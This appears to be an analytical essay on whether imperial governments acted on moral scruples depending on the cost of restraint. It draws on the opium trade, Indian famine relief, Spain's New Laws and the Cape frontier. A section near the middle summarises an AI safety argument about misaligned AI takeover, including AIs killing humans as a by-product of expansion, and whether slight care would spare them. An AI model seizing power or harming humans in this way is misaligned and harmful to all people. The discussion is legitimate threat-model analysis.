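# How the cost of restraint decided whether rulers' scruples held, and what that implies for an AI that cares slightly about humans

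## Scruples, the price of restraint, and the question about AI

Governments that ruled empires often had moral objections to what their own officials, merchants and settlers did to subject peoples. Some of those objections changed policy, but many did not. Historians and economists studying slavery, conquest and famine have asked whether the powerful act on moral concern for the weak according to how much they would have to give up. AI safety researchers now disagree over a similar question: whether a very powerful AI that cared slightly about humans would let them live because it would have to give up almost nothing to do so.

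A scruple is a ruler's moral objection to a profitable act against people under its power. The ruler may be a monarch, a parliament or a chartered company. A governor who stops a massacre only because it might provoke a revolt is not acting on a scruple. The act has to be profitable because giving it up would otherwise take no sacrifice. Restraint means giving up the act, or spending money to keep those people safe, because of a scruple. The price of restraint is what this costs the ruler, such as lost revenue, relief spending or soldiers to enforce a ban. It is more useful to measure this price as a share of the ruler's income than as a sum of money, since a million pounds may be trivial to one treasury and ruinous to another.

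The ruler does not always bear the loss from restraint. Where the profit comes from a tax or a state monopoly, giving it up costs the treasury money. Where colonists want land or labour, most of the loss falls on them, and the government in the imperial capital is affected only indirectly, because it may have to send troops to enforce its orders or risk a rebellion. Consumers may also pay higher prices, though the increase is often too small for any one household to notice. Restraint can therefore impose heavy losses on the people who have to live by a scruple while the people who hold it lose little.

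### Convictions and what they cost

The economic historian Douglass North (1988), in *Ideology and Political/Economic Institutions*, proposed that ideology appears to obey "the law of demand". By ideology he meant people's perceptions of what the world is like and what it ought to be, including their sense of what is fair. The more people have to give up to act on a conviction, the less it influences their choices, just as they buy less of a good when its price rises. He also suggested measuring a conviction's strength by the premium a person will pay to act on it instead of leaving the cost to others. In *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance* (1990), North wrote that "the lower the price of ideas, ideologies, and convictions, the more they matter".

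North was mainly interested in how political institutions lower that price. A single vote almost never decides an election, so expressing a strong conviction takes a voter only a trip to the polls. A judge with life tenure can rule on principle without risking the job. His main example was slavery. Voters in Britain in the 1830s and in the United States in 1860 could act on their abhorrence of slavery with little personal sacrifice, while slave owners stood to lose a great deal, though Britain compensated its slave owners. Those in the American South had no way within the electoral system to buy off the voters. North added that the American result might have been very different had the Northern states foreseen their losses in the Civil War.

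This claim is only about the direction of the effect. North admitted that we seldom know how steeply action falls off as the price rises, or when people have come to care more or less regardless of the price. He also accepted that some people make very large sacrifices for their beliefs. The obvious example is Britain's sixty-year effort to suppress the Atlantic slave trade, which Kaufmann and Pape (1999) call the most costly international moral action in modern history in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*.

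*Green and Greenback* (Diekmann and Preisendörfer, 2003) examines a more specific version of North's claim, the low-cost hypothesis that environmental concern has less effect on behaviour as the behaviour becomes more expensive or inconvenient. A person's attitudes should then predict fairly well whether they sort their rubbish, but poorly whether they give up their car. North expected people to act on their convictions less when doing so means giving up more. The low-cost hypothesis adds that the gap in behaviour between concerned and unconcerned people narrows. Diekmann and Preisendörfer found support for it in a random sample of 2,307 people in Germany.

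Later evidence is mixed. Farjam, Nikolaychuk and Bravo (2019) ran an online experiment with real money and real environmental consequences, and found that attitudes affected behaviour only when the cost was low. Most of the contrary findings come from places that introduced kerbside collection, which sharply reduces the effort of recycling. *The impact of attitudes and behavioral costs on environmental behavior*, a study of one such change, sets out the rival prediction from theories of rational action, that cost and attitude have separate effects, so concern makes as much difference when recycling is a nuisance as when it is easy. Both sides accept that cost matters, but they disagree about whether concern still has any effect when the cost is high. This matters for the study of empires because, if the low-cost hypothesis holds there too, proof that a government had a scruple is very weak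 evidence of what it did when restraint was costly.

### An experiment on the price of giving

Surveys of this kind rarely put an exact price on acting well. *Giving According to GARP* (Andreoni and Miller, 2002) reports a classroom experiment that did. In each decision, 176 economics students divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous other student, and a token's value depended on whether they held it or passed it on. In one decision, they divided 60 tokens worth one point each if held and two if passed, so the price of giving was half a point for every point the other student gained. Across decisions, the price ranged from 0.25 to 4. Each student made eight decisions, or eleven in the last session, and the experimenters then picked one at random and paid it out at ten cents a point.

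| Tokens to divide | Price of giving | Average tokens passed | Points the other student received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 40 | 3 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 0.33 | 12.8 | 38.4 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 14.8 | 59.2 |
| 60 | 2 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 60 | 1 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 19.4 | 38.8 |

Students gave less as the price of giving rose, however many tokens they had. Only the 34 students in the last session faced the two extreme prices, but the results for all 176 show the same pattern. Students facing high prices gave less even though they were richer, since each token they kept was worth more.

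The averages don't show how differently the students behaved. Forty students, or 22.7 percent, kept everything at every price. Another 25, or 14.2 percent, always made the two payoffs equal. With 40 tokens, that meant passing 10 when the price was one third and 30 when it was three. Eleven more gave everything away when the price was below one and kept everything when it was above one. The remaining 57 percent leaned towards one of these patterns without fitting it exactly. So about one student in seven kept to equal payoffs whatever the price, at least over the range that Andreoni and Miller offered.

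The experiment mainly tested whether generosity is consistent enough to count as a preference. It used the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which says, roughly, that a person who picks A when B was affordable should not elsewhere pick B when A was available for less. Only three of the 176 students seriously broke rules of this kind, whereas 78 percent of simulated students choosing at random on the same eight decisions broke them. In *Giving according to GARP*, a review of the experiment, Catherine Eckel (2021) concluded that transfers to others respond to price and endowment much as ordinary purchases do. This gives some reason to treat a person's care for others as a quantity that can be weighed against a cost.

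The experiment was very different from ruling an empire. The stakes were a few dollars, the recipients were fellow students, and the highest price of giving was only sixteen times the lowest. Andreoni and Miller noted that someone who looked perfectly selfish in their data might respond to price if the range were wider.

### Comparing care with cost

Let v be the largest share of its resources that an agent would give up so that the people in its power survive, and let c be the share it would have to give up to spare them. As a simple rule, the agent spares them when v is greater than c.

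Suppose an agent cares very slightly about a group of people and would give up at most one millionth of its resources to spare them (v). If sparing them takes 10 percent of its resources (c), that is 100,000 times what the agent would give up, and the people die. If c is one billionth, v is a thousand times c, and the people live, although the agent's morals are the same. For a government with a revenue of fifty million pounds, 10 percent is five million pounds and one billionth is a shilling.

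If restraint requires an agent to give up 10 percent of what it has, its behavior depends almost entirely on the strength of its scruple. An agent willing to give up a fifth will hold back, and one willing to give up a hundredth will not. If restraint requires only a billionth, both will hold back, and so will an agent with a v of a millionth. Whether the agent cares at all about those particular people then matters far more than how much it cares.

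The rule is crude. It treats sparing people as all or nothing, although real governments could take half-measures, and it assumes that the agent knows the cost and reliably acts on even its weakest preferences. The rule also needs care when people other than the ruler bear the cost. If settlers bear most of the loss, the c that matters to the home government is only the part that reaches it.

### One scruple at several prices

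The archives give much better evidence of c, the cost of restraint, than of v, how much a ruler valued it. Account books show what a government earned from a practice, but a minister's letter deploring it shows only that the minister objected, not how much they would have paid to end it. This makes comparisons between rulers unreliable. If one government spared people when it was cheap and another refused when it was expensive, the difference may be that the second cared less. A fairer test follows one government's objection to one practice as the price of restraint rises or falls. If the objection stays the same and the conduct changes, price is the likelier cause.

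The main difficulty is that the moral objection itself may change. North thought that large changes in relative prices, over time, alter people's behaviour and also "their rationalization of what constitutes standards of behavior". One of his examples was the modern family, where changes in the relative prices of work, leisure and contraception accompanied new moral attitudes and new ideas about the role of women. He thought prices could not explain all of that change, and that the relative roles of prices and ideas were far from clear.

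The American South is an example of a scruple giving way to self-interest. *Reconstructing Racism* (Grynaviski and Munger 2017) traces how slave owners moved from the founders' view of slavery as a "necessary evil" to defending it as a positive good. Racist doctrine protected the value of their property and let them explain, to themselves and to outsiders, how a good person could own slaves. In the early 1830s Virginia's legislature still debated at length a plan to end slavery gradually by deporting the children of slaves. Within five years, according to Grynaviski and Munger, opponents of slavery had largely vanished from Southern politics.

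The high cost of restraint, c, had helped to weaken the scruple, v. A historian who looked only at conduct would see restraint fail when its cost was high, and might conclude that the scruple was intact but outweighed. A later fall in the cost would help to test this, because only an intact scruple should then produce restraint. Grynaviski and Munger find that the racist ideology long outlived slavery, through Reconstruction and the segregation laws that followed. The most telling documents are therefore those in which officials go on stating an objection after they have stopped acting on it.

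### The low-cost survival argument

The argument about AI applies the same comparison to a case where restraint would require giving up very little. A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers intended, and in a takeover such AIs gain effectively all power over human affairs. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, starts from the premise that AIs with that much power and no reason to keep humans alive would end up killing them, probably as a by-product of rapidly building factories, computers and power plants on a scale that could make Earth uninhabitable. Keeping humans alive would slow this expansion slightly, and the essay puts the loss at well below one billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach. The low-cost survival argument therefore holds that humanity could survive the expansion if AIs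 cared about humans slightly, enough to give up only a tiny share of their resources. Takeover could still be deadly, because AIs might also kill people to win or keep power, and very slight concern would probably do little to stop that. Sceptics can also deny that a misaligned AI would care about humans even slightly, or doubt that so faint a preference would ever affect its actions.

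## When the ruler's own treasury paid: opium and famine relief in British India

British India had its own budget. A viceroy governed from Calcutta and answered to the Secretary of State for India, a member of the British cabinet, but Indian taxes and monopolies paid for the army, the courts and famine relief. Parliament could condemn something the Government of India did and leave the viceroy to find the money for stopping it. Opium and famine provide the strongest case that cost decided whether the government met such demands, because each time the same government faced the same duty once when it was more expensive and once when it was less. It refused to stop selling opium to China when the drug had recently supplied about a sixth of its revenue, and agreed once that share had roughly halved. It kept almost everyone alive in a regional famine in 1873–74, then let millions die three years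 later in a famine that covered much of southern and western India.

### The opium revenue and the vote of 1891

*Opium and the British Indian Empire* (Richards 2002) describes how the trade worked. Peasants in the eastern Gangetic plain grew poppy under government licence and were paid a fixed price. Two government factories processed the raw opium, and officials auctioned it at Calcutta to private merchants, who shipped most of it to China. Princely states in western India grew a rival product, Malwa opium, and the government charged a fee on every chest that crossed its territory to Bombay. In the 1880s the auctions and fees together brought in about 93.5 million rupees a year, or 16 percent of official revenue. The exports could have supplied 13 to 14 million daily smokers.

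Most of those smokers were Chinese and so not British subjects. But Britain had fought two wars with China in which opium was at issue, and the treaties that followed required China to admit the drug at a low duty. Britain could therefore have reduced the harm, so the trade belongs in a comparison of rulers' scruples.

Quakers and evangelicals objected to the opium trade on moral grounds. From 1875 to 1889 their allies in the House of Commons moved five resolutions against it and lost every time. On 10 April 1891 Sir Joseph Pease, a Quaker industrialist, moved that the way India raised its opium revenue was "morally indefensible". He wanted India to license poppy only for medicine and to stop Malwa opium from crossing its territory. MPs voted by 160 to 130 to replace the government's procedural motion with his wording. Robert Fowler, who sat for the City of London, then proposed adding that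 Britain should make up India's lost revenue. The debate ran out of time at one in the morning, before the House could vote on Fowler's addition or on the resolution itself.

Three days later the First Lord of the Treasury said that the House had not yet expressed its view on the whole question. According to Hansard, Parliament's official record, another MP asked whether ministers seriously meant to place "this unjust and intolerable burden on the English taxpayer". The Spectator wrote that obeying the vote would temporarily bankrupt the Indian government. Pease had estimated the annual cost at £3 million, and the minister who answered him at nearly £6 million.

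Later speakers often misdated the 1891 vote. Theodore Taylor, who moved the resolution of 1906, dated it to 1895, and the mover of a similar motion in 1913 dated it to 1893. Edmund Harvey gave the Commons the correct year (Hansard, 1913). The 1891 vote did not produce a formal resolution. When an MP asked in February 1893 when the government would act on it, the India Office minister replied that the House had passed no resolution for immediate abolition (Hansard). Pease put the same words to the Commons in May 1895 but lost by 176 votes to 59.

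### The Royal Commission

A Liberal government took office in 1892, and the MP who asked that question pointed out that fourteen of its members had supported Pease the year before. In June 1893 Alfred Webb proposed a Royal Commission on how to pay for ending the trade. It would have looked for savings in India's military and civil spending and asked how much temporary help the British Treasury should give, on the ground that Indians ought not to bear the cost. William Gladstone, the prime minister, proposed instead that the commission ask whether India should prohibit opium at all, what prohibition would cost, and whether Indians were willing to pay for it. Gladstone's version passed by 184 votes to 105.

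The nine commissioners heard 723 witnesses and reported against prohibition in April 1895. They found that India could not afford the lost revenue, the compensation and the cost of enforcement, and that ending exports would be futile because Chinese growers would fill the gap. They also found that opium did no widespread moral or physical damage in India, where people usually swallowed it in small pills.

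Opponents of the trade called the inquiry rigged, and some of the evidence supports them. Sir James Lyall, a retired provincial governor who sat on the Commission, privately lobbied other members against any compromise. He had told the viceroy that the inquiry's purpose seemed to be to collect enough weighty opinion for the government to shelve the question. Richards nevertheless defends the report, finding that most officials needed no prompting, that the medical evidence was sound by the standards of the day, and that Indian newspapers and most leaders of the Indian National Congress also opposed prohibition. The *Hindu* of Madras wrote that opium might be a great evil, "but national bankruptcy is a greater evil".

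If Richards is right, the Commission's majority did not simply let cost override a scruple, because they thought opium did Indians little harm. But Gladstone's terms of reference left out opium's effects on the Chinese, whose opium smoking had troubled the campaigners most. On China, the Commission argued only that restraint would be futile.

In the debate of May 1895, Henry Fowler, the Secretary of State for India, argued more openly from cost. According to Hansard, he said he was not then arguing whether the sale of opium was morally defensible, and turned to what it would cost to stop. Net revenue from opium had averaged almost 70 million rupees a year between 1887 and 1894. A fall in the value of the rupee had more than doubled what India lost on its payments in sterling. Customs officers would have to guard some 5,000 miles of frontier against smugglers, and the princely states that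 grew Malwa opium drew an average of 27 percent of their revenue from it.

### The bargain of 1907

By 1906 India had less revenue to lose by giving up opium. John Morley, the new Secretary of State for India, told the Commons that opium had provided 14 percent of India's main revenues in 1880 and now provided 7 percent. The yearly average had dropped from £5 million in the fourteen years to 1894 to £3 million in the eleven years after that. Morley estimated that about £3 million of the £4.05 million net opium revenue of 1904–05 came from opium shipped directly to China (Hansard 1906). Giving up the China trade would therefore have cost India roughly 5 percent of its main revenues.

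Morley gave the 14 and 7 percent figures on 30 May 1906, in reply to Taylor's motion that the trade was "morally indefensible" and that the government should end it quickly. The House passed the motion without a division. Morley called opium a "horrible drug", but most of his speech, as reported in Hansard (1906), was about money. He told supporters of the motion to find savings in India first and give up opium afterwards. He said that if they wanted to ask the British Chancellor for £3 million, he did not think the discussion would take long. He also denied that Parliament had any right to put the cost on Indian taxpayers. But he said that if China seriously wanted to restrict opium, Britain would agree to a plan "even though it might cost us some sacrifice".

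The remark about the Chancellor suggests how much London would pay for its scruple. The £3 million was 2 percent of the roughly £150 million that the British government then raised each year. Taylor had suggested that Britain pay for two or three years because the crime had been a national one, and Morley treated the idea as hopeless. The home government objected to the opium trade but expected the Indian treasury to bear the loss of ending it.

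In September 1906 the Chinese government ordered its subjects to give up growing and smoking opium over ten years, and in 1907 it reached an agreement with Britain. Under the terms described in *Opium, the British Empire and the Beginnings of an International Drugs Control* (Gibbon 2014), India would reduce its exports to China from a baseline of 51,000 chests a year by 5,100 chests each year until they ended, provided China reduced its own production at the same pace. The first three years were a trial. Because the limit applied to exports, officials in India could reduce their contracts with growers in advance. Each year's cut put at risk only about half of one percent of India's main revenues.

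The officials who had to find the money doubted China's sincerity. William Meyer, the financial secretary in Calcutta, refused to consider an immediate stoppage and suspected China of trying to take India's opium revenue for itself. Harvey Adamson, another senior official, who had spent much of his career in Burma, wrote that thirty years of effort there had failed to reduce opium use, and asked how China could do it in ten.

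### What India actually lost

The expected loss did not occur. The figures below show net opium revenue before and after the agreement and come from two ministerial answers in the Commons, Hansard (1911) in February and Hansard (1911) in June.

| Financial year | Net opium revenue (£ million) |
|---|---|
| 1906–07 | 3.75 |
| 1907–08 | 3.58 |
| 1908–09 | 4.65 |
| 1909–10 | 4.42 |
| 1910–11 (revised estimate) | 6.27 |

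India was selling fewer chests at much higher prices. In 1913 supporters of a faster end to the trade said that the price had risen fourfold. The windfall surprised the government in Calcutta, which had budgeted for only £3.55 million from opium in 1910–11. About half of that year's budget improvement came from the "sensationally high price of opium", as the India Office minister Edwin Montagu told the Commons (Hansard, 1911). In May 1911, when an MP asked whether British or Indian taxpayers would cover the loss, the prime minister replied that there had been none so far (Hansard, 1911).

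Montagu later gave totals for longer periods (Hansard, 1913). India's net opium receipts were £24⅓ million over the seven years from 1900 to 1906 and £28⅔ million over the six years from 1907 to 1912, a rise from about £3.5 million a year to £4.8 million. On his best estimate, the China trade brought in about £2.6 million a year before the agreement and £2.75 million a year after it. Yearly receipts from all other opium more than doubled, from about £0.8 million to £2 million. Restraint towards China therefore cost the Indian treasury nothing over those six years.

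Smokers in China paid the higher prices, and merchants carried the risk. A second agreement, in 1911, barred Indian opium from any Chinese province that had stopped growing its own. By 1913 unsold Indian opium, for which the Indian government had already been paid, had piled up in the ports, and one MP valued the stock at £8 million. Newman (1989), in *India and the Anglo-Chinese Opium Agreements, 1907–14*, notes that the protests came mainly from smaller banks and importers, and that the British consul in Shanghai thought the largest firms could survive.

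India suspended the Calcutta sales for China from April 1913 (Hansard, 1913) and never resumed them, so the trade ended about three years ahead of schedule. From then on India actually lost the money, about £2.75 million a year if the recent average is a guide. That was between 3 and 4 percent of its total revenue, which was about £80 million going by the budget figures in The Spectator (1911). Montagu told the Commons in May 1913 that an Indian finance minister could now face the loss "without excessive emotion or even panic".

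The windfall helps to explain why the policy survived and then sped up. A government losing half a percent of its revenue every year might have looked for a way out. The windfall cannot explain why India signed in 1907, since nobody in Calcutta had budgeted for it.

### Rival explanations for opium

China's decree is the most serious alternative to cost as an explanation for why Britain acted. Montagu said in 1913 that without it any sacrifice by India would have been useless, because Chinese growers would have taken over the market. The Commission had said much the same in 1895, so the decree removed one of the main arguments against acting. It probably also lowered the cost of acting. A minister had promised in 1891 that Britain would not spend a pound on powder and shot to force opium on China, so once China was determined to keep the drug out, India stood to lose much of the revenue whether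 it agreed or not.

But the decree came four months after the Commons vote, so it did not create the objection. Taylor told the House that China had also sent an official to Calcutta in 1882 to ask whether India could give up its part in the trade. Opium's share of Indian revenue was then about twice what it would be in 1906, and nothing came of the visit. This is some evidence that the revenue mattered, but it is weaker than it looks, because Taylor opposed the trade and China's own position was unsteady. Gibbon notes that in 1892 Li Hung-chang, China's leading negotiator on opium, turned down a British campaigner's plan for both countries to suppress opium together, because he cared more about the revenue.

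China also fits poorly with any general rule that cost decides whether rulers' scruples hold. One Indian official estimated that the Chinese government took about £5.4 million a year from home-grown opium and over £600,000 from Indian imports. China was still paying off a huge war indemnity, yet it set out to give up more revenue than India did and to enforce the ban on its own farmers. By 1913 even British ministers who had doubted the campaign were praising its courage.

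The Liberal landslide of 1906 explains the change less well than the fall in opium revenue does. Liberals had also governed from 1892 to 1895, with many of Pease's supporters in office, yet their prime minister replaced Webb's motion and their Secretary of State argued Pease down. Morley had sat in that cabinet. The party stated the same objection in both periods but behaved differently once less revenue was at stake.

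The case against opium had grown stronger, though. In 1905 an American commission on opium in the Philippines had reported firmly against the drug, and the United States had passed a law banning it there from 1908. Japan, Australia and New Zealand had strict laws. Morley said such evidence counted for more with him than the opinions of doctors in the Commission's report. The House, which had split 160 to 130 in 1891, now agreed without a vote. We cannot tell how much of this came from stronger feeling and how much from the smaller sum at stake, because both changed in the same decade.

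Gibbon accepts that the revenue mattered to the Government of India but argues that it was only one of several influences on British policy. He concludes from the confidential files that officials in India gave as much weight to doubts about whether China could carry out its ban as to their own financial and political stake in the trade, while the Foreign Office had commercial and strategic reasons to agree. He also shows that India went on selling opium to its own people, partly because officials feared that prohibition would cause unrest. Money was therefore not the whole story. But the government stopped defending the revenue after its importance had halved, as we would expect if the cost of restraint shaped policy, and Meyer's refusal to consider an immediate end shows that the money still mattered. That cost explains most of the refusal in the 1890s and much of India's willingness to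 agree in 1907, while China's campaign explains the date and terms of the agreement.

### Famine relief in Bihar and in the south

Sir Richard Temple, a retired Indian official, was the opium trade's strongest defender in the 1891 debate. Richards reports that Temple told the Commons he would call for ending the opium system, whatever the cost, if it were morally wrong. He had already run two famine relief campaigns for the Government of India, and cost was secondary in only one of them.

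About a million people died in Orissa, in eastern India, in 1866 after officials waited too long to import food. When the rains failed in neighbouring Bihar in 1873, the viceroy, Lord Northbrook, resolved to prevent a repetition. The government imported about 450,000 tons of rice from Burma, and Temple, who took charge of relief, gave help generously and without strict tests of need. Almost none of the some 21 million people in the affected area starved.

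The government spent about 65 million rupees (£6.5 million) on relief for one region, or about 13 percent of India's yearly revenue of around £50 million. The shortage was milder than officials had feared, and they had to sell surplus rice at a loss. Critics in Calcutta and London attacked the spending as wasteful. *The Economist* complained that Temple had taught Indians to think it the government's duty to keep them alive.

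In 1876 the monsoon failed across Madras, Bombay, Mysore and Hyderabad, in an area with about 58 million people. The viceroy, Lord Lytton, sent Temple south in January 1877 with instructions that the government could not undertake to save life regardless of cost. Temple cut a man's daily wage on relief works to the price of one pound of grain plus a small cash allowance. The labour was heavy, and people often did it in camps far from their villages. William Cornish, the chief public health officer in Madras, protested that labourers needed at least a pound and a half, with vegetables and some protein. The Madras government later raised the ration part of the way to his figure.

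Relief spending in British territory came to about 83 million rupees, more than in Bihar, but the population was nearly three times as large, so spending per head fell from about 3 rupees to less than one and a half. The government's later Famine Commission estimated about five and a quarter million excess deaths in British districts. Estimates for the whole area, including the princely states, range from about 6 million to more than 10 million, and a careful modern study puts the figure at about 8 million. Many of the dead, weakened by hunger, were killed by disease, including a malaria epidemic in 1878.

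### How much of the difference was price?

Spending at the Bihar rate in the south would have cost about 175 million rupees (more than £17 million), or around 30 percent of a year's revenue, compared with the 13 percent that Northbrook had spent. A government could sincerely fear that expense, and Lytton's instructions said that debt and taxes on that scale might do more harm than the famine. Judging by this comparison, cost explains why nobody repeated the Bihar relief in full.

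It explains the one-pound ration much less well, because the Government of India could have afforded a better one. The relief authorities recorded about 700 million person-days of relief in 1876–78. An extra half-pound of grain per person per day would have come to about 156,000 tons. At the price of the Bihar rice, that would have cost about 14 million rupees, or £1.4 million, and at double the price £2.8 million, spread over two years. The Second Afghan War, which Lytton began in 1878, cost India far more.

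Free-market doctrine, the usual alternative explanation, does not account for the contrast between the two famines. Lytton forbade officials to interfere with the price of food, and merchants went on exporting grain to Britain while people starved. Northbrook also believed in free trade, and in 1873 he refused a request from the head of the Bengal government to ban rice exports. But he bought rice abroad instead, and his government still saved almost everyone. A change of minister in London does not explain the contrast either, since Lord Salisbury was Secretary of State for India during much of the Bihar relief and the worst of the southern famine.

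The attitude to relief itself had changed. Lytton and his advisers believed that generous help would make people dependent on the state, and Temple was anxious to shed the reputation for extravagance he had gained from complaints about the cost of relief in Bihar. That earlier expense therefore helped weaken the later sense of duty. Price explains much of the difference in total spending, but the harshness of the ration owed more to a weaker scruple.

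The Famine Commission reported in 1880, and from 1883 the provinces adopted Famine Codes on its advice. The Codes listed warning signs, such as rising prices and unusual migration. When these appeared, officials were to open relief works, pay a wage that would keep a labourer healthy, feed those who could not work, and suspend the land tax. The government had also begun to set aside 15 million rupees a year for famine, between 2 and 3 percent of its revenue. This spread an expense that might take up a third of one year's revenue over many years, though the Afghan war soon drew money away from the fund.

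The Codes gave officials a standard to follow, but famines in 1896–97 and 1899–1900 still killed at least a million people each. During the second, the viceroy, Lord Curzon, said that a government would be open to serious criticism if it endangered its finances through lavish charity, but guilty of a public crime if it weakened people's self-reliance with indiscriminate alms.

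## When settlers paid: the New Laws, the Cape frontier and the Black Hills

British officials in India had to pay for restraint from their own budget. In Spain in the 1540s, Britain in the 1830s and the United States in the 1870s, the home government objected to what its own colonists were doing, or wanted to do, to the people whose land they had entered. Honouring the objection would have cost the colonists far more than the treasury. All three governments still gave way, so a ruler's own losses are not the only thing that can defeat a scruple. Spain repealed its most ambitious law within three years, the United States stopped defending its treaty after seven, and Britain gave back land it had annexed, then annexed it again eleven years later.

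### Spain's New Laws

The Spaniards who conquered Mexico and Peru mostly served without pay, and the Crown rewarded them with encomiendas. An encomienda entitled its holder to tribute and labour from particular Indian communities. In return, the holder had to protect them and have them taught Christianity. The grant did not include land, and the Indians legally remained free subjects of the Crown, but many holders worked them to death. From 1536 a holder could pass an encomienda on to one heir, and it lapsed when that heir died.

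Bartolomé de Las Casas, a Dominican friar who had once held an encomienda, spent decades describing these abuses to the court. On 20 November 1542 Charles V, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, issued the New Laws. *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542*, an English extract in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook, includes clauses that hurt very different groups.

| Clause | Who stood to lose | Effect on the Crown's income | What happened |
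|---|---|---|---|
| No new encomiendas, and existing ones pass to the Crown when the holder dies | Every settler family with a grant | Gained the tribute | Charles repealed it in 1545 |
| Officials, bishops, monasteries and hospitals give up their encomiendas at once | Fewer people, most of them dependent on the Crown | Gained the tribute | Stayed in force |
| Nobody may enslave an Indian, even in war or rebellion | Slave raiders and buyers | Lost its fifth of captives | Stayed in force, with exceptions |
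| Slaves go free unless the owner can prove title | Slave owners | Little change | Judges freed thousands from about 1550 |
| Pearl fishing stops if the divers' deaths cannot be avoided | Pearl merchants | Would lose its fifth of the pearls | Fishing went on |

The pearl clause has the strongest language. Charles declared that he valued the divers' lives "much more highly (as is right)" than the profit from pearls. But he left the decision to a bishop and a judge in Venezuela, and the Crown kept collecting its share of the pearls for decades.

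The inheritance clause would have moved the settlers' main source of income to the king within a generation. The laws were harsher on settlers in Peru, where Charles also ordered his officials to take the Indians away at once from the leading culprits in the recent civil war between the followers of Francisco Pizarro and Diego de Almagro. Nearly every Spaniard of standing in Peru had taken a side.

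Blasco Núñez Vela, the first viceroy, arrived in 1544 determined to apply the laws. The judges of his high court arrested him and put him on a ship, and Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's brother, took over the government. Núñez Vela got free, gathered about 440 men, and died on 18 January 1546 in a battle near Quito against Pizarro's 700. In Mexico the king's inspector met such hostility that he suspended the inheritance clause and let the settlers appeal. The heads of the Franciscans, Dominicans and Augustinians in Mexico, whose friars had often defended the Indians, travelled to Europe to support the appeal, arguing that the colony could not survive without encomiendas. Charles gave way in October 1545.

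He then sent a churchman, Pedro de la Gasca, to recover Peru. Gasca brought the repeal and the power to pardon rebels, but no army from Spain. By April 1548 he had collected 1,600 men, and when they met Pizarro's 900 outside Cuzco, about 800 of the rebels deserted or were captured. Gasca lost one man. He had Pizarro executed and then rewarded the settlers who had come over to him with encomiendas, the same grants the Crown had tried to abolish.

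In 1549 the Crown took a smaller step and forbade holders to demand labour in place of tribute. When officials in Peru began to apply the rule, Francisco Hernández Girón, who had fought on the viceroy's side in 1546, led a new revolt in 1553. The Crown needed a year to defeat him.

### Did the ban on slavery last because it was cheaper?

The Crown's accounts suggest that ending inheritance would have brought the king more tribute, while ending slavery cost him his share of the captives. He still gave up the first reform and kept the second, because the settlers would have been harder to control if he had ended inheritance. That clause threatened every leading family at once, in colonies where he had no standing army.

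The ban on new slavery threatened fewer people. The great conquests were largely over, so there were fewer captives to sell. Employers could buy African slaves, whom the New Laws did not free, or use Indian workers whom officials assigned to them at low wages. Judges also released existing slaves case by case, so owners did not all lose them at once. The clause on officials supports the same explanation. It took encomiendas away as surely as the inheritance clause did, and faster, but most of the people who lost them owed their jobs to the king and could hardly rebel.

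Charles had already banned the enslavement of Indians in 1530, while Spanish armies were still conquering new territory, but he withdrew the ban in 1534 after settlers protested. He banned it again in 1542, when slave raiding mattered less to the colonies.

But the scruple against slavery was probably stronger too. Many churchmen who defended the encomienda condemned the enslavement of Indians, and Pope Paul III had declared in 1537 that no one was to deprive them of their liberty. We cannot tell from the laws alone how much of the ban's survival came from stronger conviction and how much from weaker resistance.

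Chile is more informative, because the ban was already in place when war made it harder to uphold. In 1598 the Mapuche, who had never accepted Spanish rule, killed the governor, and over the next few years they destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River. The Crown had to keep a permanent army there, paid with silver from Peru. In 1608 Philip III allowed his forces to enslave Mapuche captured in the war, including boys over ten and a half and girls over nine and a half. In 1542 Charles had explicitly refused to accept war or rebellion as grounds for enslavement. Captives gave badly paid soldiers extra income and settlers labour. The Crown did not end the exception until the 1670s.

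### Queen Adelaide Province

The Xhosa, a cattle-keeping people on the eastern border of Britain's Cape Colony, had been losing land to the colony for decades when they invaded it in December 1834. The governor, Sir Benjamin D'Urban, drove them back. In May 1835 he annexed the country between the Keiskamma and Kei rivers and named it Queen Adelaide Province. It covered some 7,000 square miles, according to Lester's *Settlers, the State and Colonial Power* (1998). D'Urban meant to expel the clans that had fought and to settle white farmers on much of the land. His army could not expel them, so in September he made treaties that turned more than 70,000 Xhosa into British subjects. The colony's whole population was then about 150,000.

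Lord Glenelg, the Secretary of State for War and the Colonies, sent his answer on 26 December 1835. *A Reappraisal of the Governorship of Sir Benjamin D'Urban* (Lancaster, 1980) quotes it at length. Glenelg concluded that the Xhosa had had "ample justification" for the war. The colony had pushed them off their land, and its armed patrols had taken cattle from whole villages to punish thefts that others had committed. A British officer had reported with some pride the burning of about 12,000 huts, which Glenelg condemned as vengeance with no military use. He told D'Urban to prepare the colonists to give up the province by the end of 1836. Written treaties with the chiefs would replace direct rule.

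Glenelg also objected to the cost. The Kei frontier was longer than the old one and farther from the colony's main strength. The new province would need soldiers and officials that a poor colony could not afford, and Britain would not add to the regular troops it already kept at the Cape. He wrote that the most Britain could gain from such a war was insignificant beside the outlay.

William IV refused to let Glenelg overrule the governor before hearing his defence, so the despatch was not quite a final order. D'Urban took this as a chance to show that the annexation worked, but he did not send his main reply until June 1836. The colony had given up the province by the end of that year, and Glenelg dismissed D'Urban in May 1837.

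Many colonists hated the decision, but they could not hold the land against the Xhosa without British soldiers, so London could impose restraint by declining to pay for an occupation. From the mid-1830s thousands of Dutch-speaking farmers left the colony in what became known as the Great Trek, partly because of the decision, but also because of the end of slavery and the principle that people of all colours were equal before the law. Parliament passed an act in 1836 that let the Cape's courts punish crimes beyond the frontier, but Britain had few means of arresting anyone there, so Glenelg had much less control over the colonists who had left.

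His treaties lasted until 1846, when another war broke out. John Fairbairn, a Cape Town newspaper editor who had long defended the Xhosa, now wanted them conquered. He argued that the colonists had proved during the treaty years that they were not the aggressors, and that if conquest cost a million pounds, the money had to be found. In December 1847 Sir Harry Smith, the officer who had reported the burning of the huts, returned as governor. He put his foot on the neck of Maqoma, a defeated Xhosa chief, and again annexed the land between the Keiskamma and the Kei, this time as British Kaffraria.

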